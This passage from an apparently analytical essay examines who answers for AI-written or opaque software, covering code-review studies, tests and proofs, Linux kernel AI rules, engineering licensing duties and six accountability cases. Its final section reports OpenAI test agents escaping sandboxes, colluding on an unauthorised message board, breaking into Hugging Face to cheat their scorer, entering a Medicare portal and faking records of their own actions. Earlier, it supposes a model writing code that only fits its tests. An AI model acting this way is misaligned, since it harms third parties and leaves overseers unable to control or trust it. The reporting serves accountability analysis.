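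He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are weak tests of quality. A change that leaves out a delay term can stay in a program for years before anyone has a reason to undo it, and the company may have used AI mostly for safer changes. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

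When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month at this company, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human reviewer, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. Review became thinner because there was so much more to review, not because reviewers were more lenient with AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits* points in a similar direction. It found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among the people it calls fleet operators, the review rate was only about 50% before AI agents came into use, and then fell below 30%.

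In open-source projects, the problem may instead be that AI-assisted code gets too little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by humans and AI together closed without any explicit review. People without ownership of the code submitted 67.5% of all the joint pull requests. Projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than similar ones from core members, but the pattern was reversed for pull requests that people wrote alone.

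A missing review matters more when a model wrote the code, because the reviewer may be the first person to think about each line, which someone writing code by hand would already have done. The developer who requested the model's code may have read it carefully before submitting it, but review statistics don't record that.

An engineer may also understand the model's code less well than she thinks. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, then tested them on it. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and those without one scored 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who simply delegated. The experiment measured what people learned about a library, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they could defend a particular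 piece of code. A study by Martin-Lopez and others, cited by He and colleagues, also found that AI help weakened developers' understanding of their code.

For the braking function, a fairly modest understanding would be enough. The engineer has to know that the requirement includes a delay and notice that the line with v²/12 leaves it out, but she doesn't need to know how the model came to write that line.

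### Letting tests decide

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming handbook *Clean Code*, announced in July 2026 that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". Seemann quotes the announcement in his October 2026 essay. Martin said that if he read the code, he would lose the productivity he gained from the agents. Instead he checked their work with unit tests, scenarios written in structured plain English, measures of test coverage, mutation testing and other methods, and he had "very high confidence" in the code that passed. Seemann notes that Martin has since backed away from this approach.

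Mutation testing checks how well a program's tests catch errors. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing a 12 with an 11, and runs the tests on each altered version. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak to detect that change.

Suppose a model leaves out the delay when it writes the braking function, and then makes the same mistake in the tests. One test requires the car to start braking 33.3 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s. The faulty function passes, even though the car starts braking 30 m too late. When the mutation tool changes the 12 to an 11, the distance becomes 36.4 m and the test fails, so the tool reports that the tests are working well. Coverage is also complete, so every check succeeds.

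The engineer would have exposed the fault if she had calculated 63.3 m from the requirement herself and written it into a test. If the test is written as a plain-English scenario, a safety manager who can't read code can still check the number. So an engineer who doesn't read the code has to read the tests, or at least the part that states what the program should do. Seemann says that the most common mistake in test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code, is leaving out a test, and that the programmer may not realise it is missing.

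A program can also pass its tests only because it was written to fit them. If a model has access to the tests and they use only 20 m/s, it might produce a function that returns 63.3 at that speed and v²/12 at every other. Another test at a speed the model wasn't given would catch this, and so would reading the code. The engineer with the braking function could read the code but chooses not to, while an engineer who relies on tests for an obstacle detector doesn't have that option.

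Seemann nevertheless thinks that reading the code isn't essential in principle. Human reviewers miss defects too, so an AI-driven process only needs to be better than the human one. He doesn't claim that any process is that good, but he asks what would happen if one were and a serious defect still got through. He imagines a programmer telling a judge that the language model wrote the bug. The judge replies that the programmer signed off on the release, and that a court can sentence him but can't send a language model to prison.

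The judge's reply establishes that the engineer has to answer for the code, but not that he did anything wrong. He had a good reason to use his process if it let through fewer defects than careful human review, but not if he had no evidence of that and signed because everyone else did.

Seemann expects people to gamble that unread code will do no harm. He compares them with drivers in Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026 on condition that the person behind the wheel stays responsible. Suppose one unread release in 2,000 causes serious harm, and an engineer signs 50 a year for ten years. Her chance of signing at least one harmful release is about 22%. Out of a hundred engineers with the same habits, about 22 could face Seemann's judge, while the rest would retire believing that their method was sound. If signing unread code of this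 kind is reckless, all hundred were reckless, not only the 22, and an employer or professional body that wants to stop it has to act before anyone gets hurt.

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues against releasing unread code in most professional settings, on the grounds that "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand". Taken literally, this would let an engineer escape responsibility for a crash by making sure she never understood the braking function. A more plausible claim is that an engineer who doesn't understand the code can't do what responsibility requires, such as explaining and repairing a failure, though she is still responsible for having released it.

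Ewerlöf's practical advice is more careful than his slogan. He lists four kinds of software that people can produce without reading the code: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results someone can check, and deliberate attacks, which are meant to cause harm. For everything else, he thinks the time an engineer spends understanding the code should depend on how much risk is tolerable, which depends on how many people use the software, whether a failure can spread, and how quickly anyone would notice it. By that standard, someone certainly needs to read the one-line braking function, but not a script that renames holiday photographs.

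### Checking a proof

An engineer could also ask the model to prove that its code does what she wants. She writes a specification in a formal language, and the model produces a program and a proof that the program meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks that every step of the proof follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules. The checker can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. It rejects a faulty proof however the model found it, so the model's opacity is much less of a problem here than with tests, which can only sample the program's behaviour.

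The engineer now has to trust the specification. Suppose she requires the braking distance to be at least 1.5v + v²/12 at every speed v. A function that returns 10,000 m at all speeds meets this requirement, and the model could easily prove it. The car would then brake for anything within ten kilometres. She has to add an upper limit, for instance that the distance may be at most 5 m more than the formula gives. Any program that satisfies both conditions will brake at a sensible distance on a dry road. Neither condition covers wet roads, and the checker cannot detect that omission.

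If the car later fails to stop in the rain, an investigator can find the assumption of 6 m/s² in the specification and ask her why she made it. Outsiders can challenge her reasons even if nobody has read the program. But if a model also drafted the specification and she approved it without reading it, the proof shows only that the model's program matches the model's specification.

Specifications can also be long. The most abstract specification of seL4, the operating system core that Klein and colleagues verified, ran to about 4,900 lines, compared with 8,700 lines of C code. Reading it is less work than reading the code, but still a substantial task. Much software also has requirements that nobody knows how to state formally, such as that a booking website should be easy to use.

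### Why programmers don't read what compilers produce

Programmers already take responsibility for code they haven't read. They write in a language such as C, and very few ever look at the machine instructions the compiler produces. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), compared AI to compilers in October 2026 in an argument about whether contributors should have to disclose their use of AI. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports his sarcastic suggestion that anyone who judges competence by tools should also ban compilers, since a person who can't write the kernel in assembler (a notation for individual machine instructions) clearly doesn't understand what the machine is doing.

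He argued that using a tool doesn't prove ignorance. In the same message he wrote that he expects people "to understand what they are doing", and he did not conclude that contributors may submit code they don't understand. A C programmer who ignores the machine instructions still understands the C code. The comparison would support releasing unread AI-written code only if a request to a model were like a C program, but the two differ in several ways.

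A published standard defines the meaning of a C program fairly exactly. If the compiler turns 1.5v + v²/12 into instructions that calculate something else, the compiler is wrong, and anyone can demonstrate this. The request "Write a function that brakes in time to stop" has no such definition. If a model's code leaves out the delay (the 1.5v term), the model may have misinterpreted the request, or the person who made it may have specified too little.

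Compilers also normally produce the same instructions each time from the same source code, version and settings, while a model may write a different program each time someone repeats a request. Engineers can limit this problem by keeping the program the model wrote, testing it and releasing exactly that text. The problem becomes serious if they treat the request as the master copy. An engineer who adds a sentence about cyclists to the request and regenerates the program may also get new code for vans, and her old test results no longer apply.

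Finally, there is much better evidence about compilers. They do contain mistakes, and in 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. But thousands of programmers use the same compiler, so one user's discovery protects the others, whereas an error in the braking function that a model wrote for one carmaker may exist nowhere else.

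Aviation engineers don't trust even compilers without evidence. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is fit for that use. They can usually avoid this for a compiler by testing the compiled program. For the most safety-critical software, they must also examine any machine instructions that they can't trace directly to the source code. It seems unlikely that anyone could qualify a general-purpose language model this way, because nobody can define the correct output for every request it might receive.

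The comparison is much closer when a checked proof accompanies the model's code. The formal specification, which has an exact meaning, then takes the place of the C program. It doesn't matter if the model writes a different program next time, as long as the new one also has a valid proof.

### The rules for contributing to Linux

The Linux kernel has a carefully argued policy on AI-written code. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin. The certificate is mainly about whether the contributor has the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence, and it does not guarantee that the code works.

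The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it. The documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Contributors who can't do so should not submit the work, and if they do, maintainers (the developers in charge of each part of the kernel) may reject it without a detailed review.

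These rules followed a case in which Sasha Levin, an Nvidia engineer and kernel maintainer, submitted a change without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, other developers reviewed and tested the change, but it made the kernel slower. Torvalds admitted that they had not reviewed it properly, partly because nobody had labelled it as AI-generated. Levin then pushed for a written policy. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that maintainers insisted that a human be accountable for every change and did not want purely machine-generated submissions.

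Under the first version of the policy, which came with Linux 7.0, contributors were asked to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. The maintainers agreed to abandon the tag on 8 October 2026, and the current text no longer includes it. Linux Stans reports the figures behind the decision: 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, about 10%, carried the tag, although one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

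So few people used the tag that its absence meant almost nothing. If 60% of changes had AI help, 10% carried the tag and nobody added it by mistake, an untagged change would still have a 56% chance of being AI-assisted. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, opposed dropping the tag without a replacement. He argued that a rule makes a project's expectations clear even if some people break it, and he worried that contributors would now resist when a maintainer asked them about AI. He has a point, and the record matters too, because an investigator who finds a strange line five years later needs to know whether the person who signed it ever had a reason for it. The guidelines still ask contributors to disclose their tools and prompts in the text that accompanies a change, which would help the investigator far more than a tag, but only if contributors do it.

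Other projects have different rules. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI-generated code, while Mesa, a graphics library, requires people to understand the generated code they submit. NetBSD's rule is simpler to state but no easier to enforce, since it also depends on contributors' honesty. A maintainer can partly test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, but the contributor could paste in a model's answers.

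The kernel's developers increasingly use models to check code as well as to write it. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a reviewing bot called Sashiko and a plan to run several models on each change to weed out false findings. Torvalds has used a model to help him with a reported bug in human-written code that was too obscure for him to follow. According to Linux Stans, a test program confirmed that bug and exposed three more, all dating from 2013. The model helped Torvalds understand the code, so models don't always reduce understanding, but he also had a test to check what he had learned.

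### Responsible charge

Licensed engineers in the United States have long had to answer for work that others drafted. An engineer who puts her seal on a bridge design need not have drawn it, but she must have been in "responsible charge" of it. The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active engagement in the engineering process from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions herself, or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents that others prepared, without having taken part in the design, does not meet this standard.

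The NSPE's definition is stricter than the kernel's policy. A programmer who reads and fully understands every line of a function that a model wrote might satisfy Torvalds, but she wouldn't meet the NSPE's definition unless she had also shaped the design.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the society's ethics board, applies the definition to an invented case. Engineer A, an environmental engineer whose mentor has retired, uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater pollutant and the plans for modifying groundwater infrastructure. She checks the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles. She gives the plans only a cursory review, and the client finds that dimensions are misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations are missing.

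The board found nothing unethical in using AI to draft plans, but it faulted Engineer A for sealing them and handing them over without having kept responsible charge. It said that AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. The board accepted that the report was under her direction and control, though it criticised her for uploading the client's information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It had taken a similar view of computer-aided design about 35 years earlier. Engineers could seal such drawings, it held then, if they had prepared them or directed those who did.

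The opinion is less clear about why the report passed. Engineer A gathered the information, refined her prompts and checked the draft. If that is enough involvement, responsible charge of AI-written work may require only sensible instructions and a good review. The board compares AI to an engineering intern, whose recommendations an engineer should challenge and understand before accepting. But an intern can usually say what he was unsure about, and his supervisor learns which mistakes he tends to make. A model's stated uncertainty may not reflect its actual uncertainty, and a new version may make different mistakes. On disclosure, the board says in its discussion that AI's contribution to the documents warranted it, but concludes that Engineer A had no ethical obligation to tell the client unless her contract required it.

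State rules give the duty more detail. According to NC Construction News' *Law*, a licensed engineer in North Carolina must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. She must have and use the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) makes her completely responsible however much AI helped, and requires her to keep detailed records, including input and output data, to demonstrate that she was in charge.

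Most American programmers have no engineering licence, so these duties don't bind them. NSPE (2023) wants people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If the programmer of the braking function had to meet North Carolina's rule, she would need to know why a car needs the delay and explain how she had checked for it, but she wouldn't need to explain why the model left it out.

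The company that He and colleagues studied would have to change more than its reviewers would. A reviewer there could presumably reject a pull request. But her workload had doubled, and management was counting how many changes got through, so she would often have lacked the time to find a reason to reject one.

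## Who was held responsible when software caused harm?

An employer or a licensing board can decide in advance who should answer for a piece of software. After an accident, investigators, prosecutors and juries decide whom to hold responsible, and they may choose someone else. We examine six well-documented cases, three involving programs that people wrote and three involving neural models. For each, we consider what investigators could inspect, whom people held responsible and in which sense, and whether the outcome depended on anyone reading the software's reasoning.

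### Therac-25: a fault that nobody found by reading

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six people massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the main account. According to BTW Media, it is based on regulators' records in the United States and Canada, letters, and testimony from lawsuits. No official body investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software and controlled its quality, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*. One programmer wrote most of the software and then left the company. AECL employees who testified in a lawsuit couldn't describe his training or experience.

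The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or use a much stronger beam to produce X-rays. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the program could miss part of the correction and fire the strong beam with nothing to weaken or spread it. This was a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which simultaneous processes act. *Therac-25 software development and design* traces it to processes that shared memory without proper coordination, based on AECL's documents about its later modifications.

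AECL had the code but did not find this fault by reading it. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. They suspected a faulty switch, changed the machine and claimed an enormous improvement in safety. The following spring, after two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, the hospital's physicist and the operator typed the same treatment over and over until the error message came back. They found that the failure depended on how fast the operator typed, and told AECL how to reproduce it.

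The last overdose had a different cause. The program checked the machine's position only when a certain variable was not zero. Each pass through a routine added one to the variable, which could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a key at that moment, the program skipped the check. The error is easy to follow once explained, but a reviewer who didn't already suspect the line of code that added one could easily have missed it.

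Whether the programmer deserves blame is unclear, partly because it is hard to say how much a programmer in the 1970s should have known about race conditions. The case against AECL is stronger. The older Therac-20 had the race condition too, but hardware safeguards stopped the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. AECL left such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software, yet its safety analysis excluded software errors. A manager could have questioned both decisions without knowing how to program. Leveson and Turner consider the case unusual because it involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements.

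The US Food and Drug Administration declared AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine defective in 1986 and made the company correct it. Injured patients and bereaved families sued, but AECL settled out of court, so no court ruled on whether the programmer or his managers were at fault.

### Bookout v. Toyota: reading the code for a jury

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry accelerated out of control in Eufaula, Oklahoma, and crashed. The driver, Jean Bookout, was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Her lawyers blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

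An earlier ten-month federal review, which included NASA, had found no electronic cause for such incidents, though a National Academy of Sciences panel said nobody could rule out software. Claims Journal (2013) reported that one of Bookout's lawyers told the jury that NASA's engineers "couldn't understand the code". His firm, Beasley Allen, also says that Toyota withheld important parts of the code from the engineers. Both claims come from one side of a lawsuit, but either would explain how a competent review could miss a real fault.

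Bookout's experts had far better access. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), the software engineer Michael Barr describes leading a team of seven engineers who read the code in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012. His report, finished in April 2013, ran to more than 800 pages. The public could not read it because the parties filed it under seal. According to Cole Legal Group (2013), only two of the firm's lawyers could enter the source-code database, and Toyota opposed a request to admit more. Although people had written the program, an outsider needed a lawsuit, a court order and more than a year to inspect it.

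Safety Research & Strategies (2013) summarises what the jury heard. Philip Koopman, another expert, testified that the software had more than 10,000 global variables, which are values that any part of a program can read or change. The academic standard is zero, and he said he didn't need to examine all 10,000 to know the software was unsafe. He and Barr also criticised Toyota for not having its code peer reviewed and never checking the code in a second processor, which a supplier had provided. Barr concluded that one of the programs running side by side in the engine computer, called "Task X" in open court, had more likely than not stopped working and caused the acceleration.

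Reading the code showed only that this could happen, so the jury needed other evidence that it had happened in Bookout's car. Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* mentions the testimony of the driver, who survived, and very long tyre marks that supported her claim that she had tried to stop. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013) reports that the jury also found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, the extra money a court awards to punish a defendant.

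Toyota had won three similar jury trials in which the plaintiffs did not allege this software defect. That suggests Barr's work made a difference, although the tyre marks and the surviving driver may have mattered too. Reading the code, with its ten thousand global variables, probably contributed more to the finding of a defect than to the finding of recklessness, which concerns how people worked. A jury can understand a missing code review without any knowledge of programming.

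The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* contained questions about two Toyota companies but none about individual engineers. The jurors held Toyota liable and judged its conduct severely, but did not decide which employees should have acted differently.

### The Post Office: when the wrong people had to answer

Fujitsu developed Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post office branches. Horizon's errors sometimes made money appear to be missing. According to BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, this led to more than 900 wrongful prosecutions of subpostmasters, the people who ran branches, between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* puts the total at about 1,000 people, of whom only 50 to 60 escaped conviction.

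One of them was Jo Hamilton, whom prosecutors charged in 2006 over a £36,000 shortfall at her branch in Hampshire, as the BBC recounts. She knew how much Horizon showed she owed but could not find out how it had calculated the figure. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for evidence about Horizon's errors before her trial in 2010. The judges let the case proceed without full disclosure, and a jury convicted her of theft. The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence.

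Fujitsu's programmers could read Horizon's code because people had written it, and some of them investigated its faults. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the Horizon Online version could show false gains and losses. *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes Williams's finding that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate.

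Reports of the errors were enough for these employees to meet the epistemic condition for blame, "knew or should have known," without reading any code. Fujitsu's log of known errors was also important in the civil case that more than 500 subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. In 2019, the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the problems. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

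For years, courts held subpostmasters criminally responsible for losses that had never happened, and the consequences went beyond fines and prison. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports Williams's finding that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them.

Since then, responsibility has moved mainly to institutions. TechMarketView (2025) quotes Williams blaming individuals as well as the Post Office and Fujitsu as organisations. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* says that 9,100 people have received more than £1.2 billion, an average of about £130,000 each. The state owns the Post Office, so much of this cost falls on taxpayers, most of whom had nothing to do with Horizon. It is less clear what will happen to the people who knew. A police investigation was still under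 way when Williams's first volume appeared in July 2025. He left the detailed evidence about what people knew to later volumes, and a year later the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still featured the first prominently.

Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report* puts the Inquiry at 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents. A few of those documents would have helped Misra in 2010.

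### Tempe: a reconstruction from logs

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 combined trained models with written code. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators could use the car's logs to reconstruct in detail the last seconds before the crash.

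The system detected Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was about 110 m away, travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s). Under the written braking rule used in earlier examples, 1.5v + v²/12, a car at that speed needs only 63 m to stop. But the NTSB found that the system's label for her alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and Smart Cities Dive reports that it never classified her as a pedestrian. According to *Blind Spot*, the system restarted its tracking each time the label changed, so it failed to detect that she was moving into the car's path. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, with about 21 m left. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually.

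People had decided that the software should discard an object's history when its label changed, that it need not account for jaywalkers, and that it should not brake hard in an emergency. The NTSB could identify and criticise all of these choices, even though nobody could explain the weights behind a particular label. Its investigators didn't have to know why the labels kept changing, because any detector will sometimes switch between two labels, and competent engineers would plan for that.

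Uber also reran the crash with revised software and told the NTSB that the new system would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). The claim came from the company under investigation, but it concerned a specific event with recorded data, so an independent expert with access to the software and the data could have checked it.

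The evidence about Uber itself was at least as damaging. The group testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was responsible for watching the road, but she had been looking at her phone.

The NTSB gave the Uber operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's lax oversight. These findings are about causes, since the NTSB does not decide who is liable or to blame.

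An Arizona prosecutor announced in March 2019 that she saw no basis for charging Uber criminally, but another prosecutor's office charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

This difference probably arose because a video of someone looking down is simple evidence against one person, whereas a poor safety culture consists of many people's decisions, few of which look criminal in isolation. The car's opaque software is a less likely reason, since the NTSB had explained Uber's part in the crash quite thoroughly. Prosecutors would probably have faced the same difficulty if people had written every line of the software.

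### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing responsibility by percentage

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

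In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest. It valued the harm at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla's total of $243 million may not be final. Tesla says the two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, or $129 million, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is three times all the compensation, or $387 million, which would leave the $200 million award unchanged.

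Autopilot used neural models to interpret its camera images, but the jury could reach its verdict without hearing why any model had produced a particular output. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. The main questions were whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on such a road, whether it did enough to keep them attentive, and what it had led them to believe. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue on appeal that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would create a duty to fit features that are not standard in other cars. People can argue about which features engineers should have included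 without examining the models' weights.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing the car's data from just before the crash. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the company said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the evidence wasn't there. As in the Horizon cases, the party with the most to lose had controlled the evidence, but these plaintiffs had the resources to find it.

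Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla should not be punished because the jury blamed the driver most and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The first point is weak. If a landlord knowingly rents out a flat with a faulty gas alarm and a tenant carelessly starts a fatal leak, a jury might reasonably assign the tenant two-thirds of the responsibility and still think the landlord deserved punishment. As for whether Tesla acted badly enough, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, ruled that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

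Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported on 9 November that Tesla was asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside and blaming McGee's recklessness. If Tesla succeeds, the main example of a jury holding a carmaker liable over driver-assistance software will lose most of its force.

### OpenAI's agents: a great deal of reasoning to read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

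Unlike Uber's car, these agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examine about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical. An investigator would have struggled to establish any of this from network logs alone.

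There was far more reasoning than the three researchers could read in their six days, however. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Even if they averaged only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all. The researchers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have deceived them without their noticing.

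The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In at least 7% of them, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers. The written reasoning may not have reflected the agents' actual reasoning, a problem for any investigation that relies on such records.

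OpenAI also limited what they could conclude. It chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information from their report, though they were free to say whether the removals were important. They did not accept payment. Their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation, where human responsibility was most likely to lie. METR wants such investigations to go further and examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like the NTSB's. That comparison seems fair, because the NTSB could publish criticism of Uber's management whether or not Uber agreed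 to that line of inquiry.

Most of what is known about people's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI. Its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had systems for monitoring written reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. The version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to raise a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't.

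These are familiar failures to assign duties and pass on information, like the one in the braking example, where nobody told the programmer that the sensor module no longer added the delay. They suggest that OpenAI as an organisation was at fault. But its account names no individuals, and an outsider can't tell whether the team that noticed the problem in May failed to report it or reported it to someone who did nothing.

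In the second incident, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gathering figures on public health spending got into a non-public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

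OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff instead of ministers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

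This was accountability in almost exactly Bovens's sense, with the parliamentary committee as the forum. Its members could ask why OpenAI had taken weeks to mention the incident without knowing why the agent had entered the portal. But the committee heard about the incident only because the company chose to report it, and the consequences so far have been slight. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, that the police opened no investigation and that OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty.

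In November 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans to make reporting such incidents compulsory and to create a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Officials will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Such an offence would shift attention from the agent's reasoning to the company's precautions, which people can give reasons for.

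### What the comparison can support

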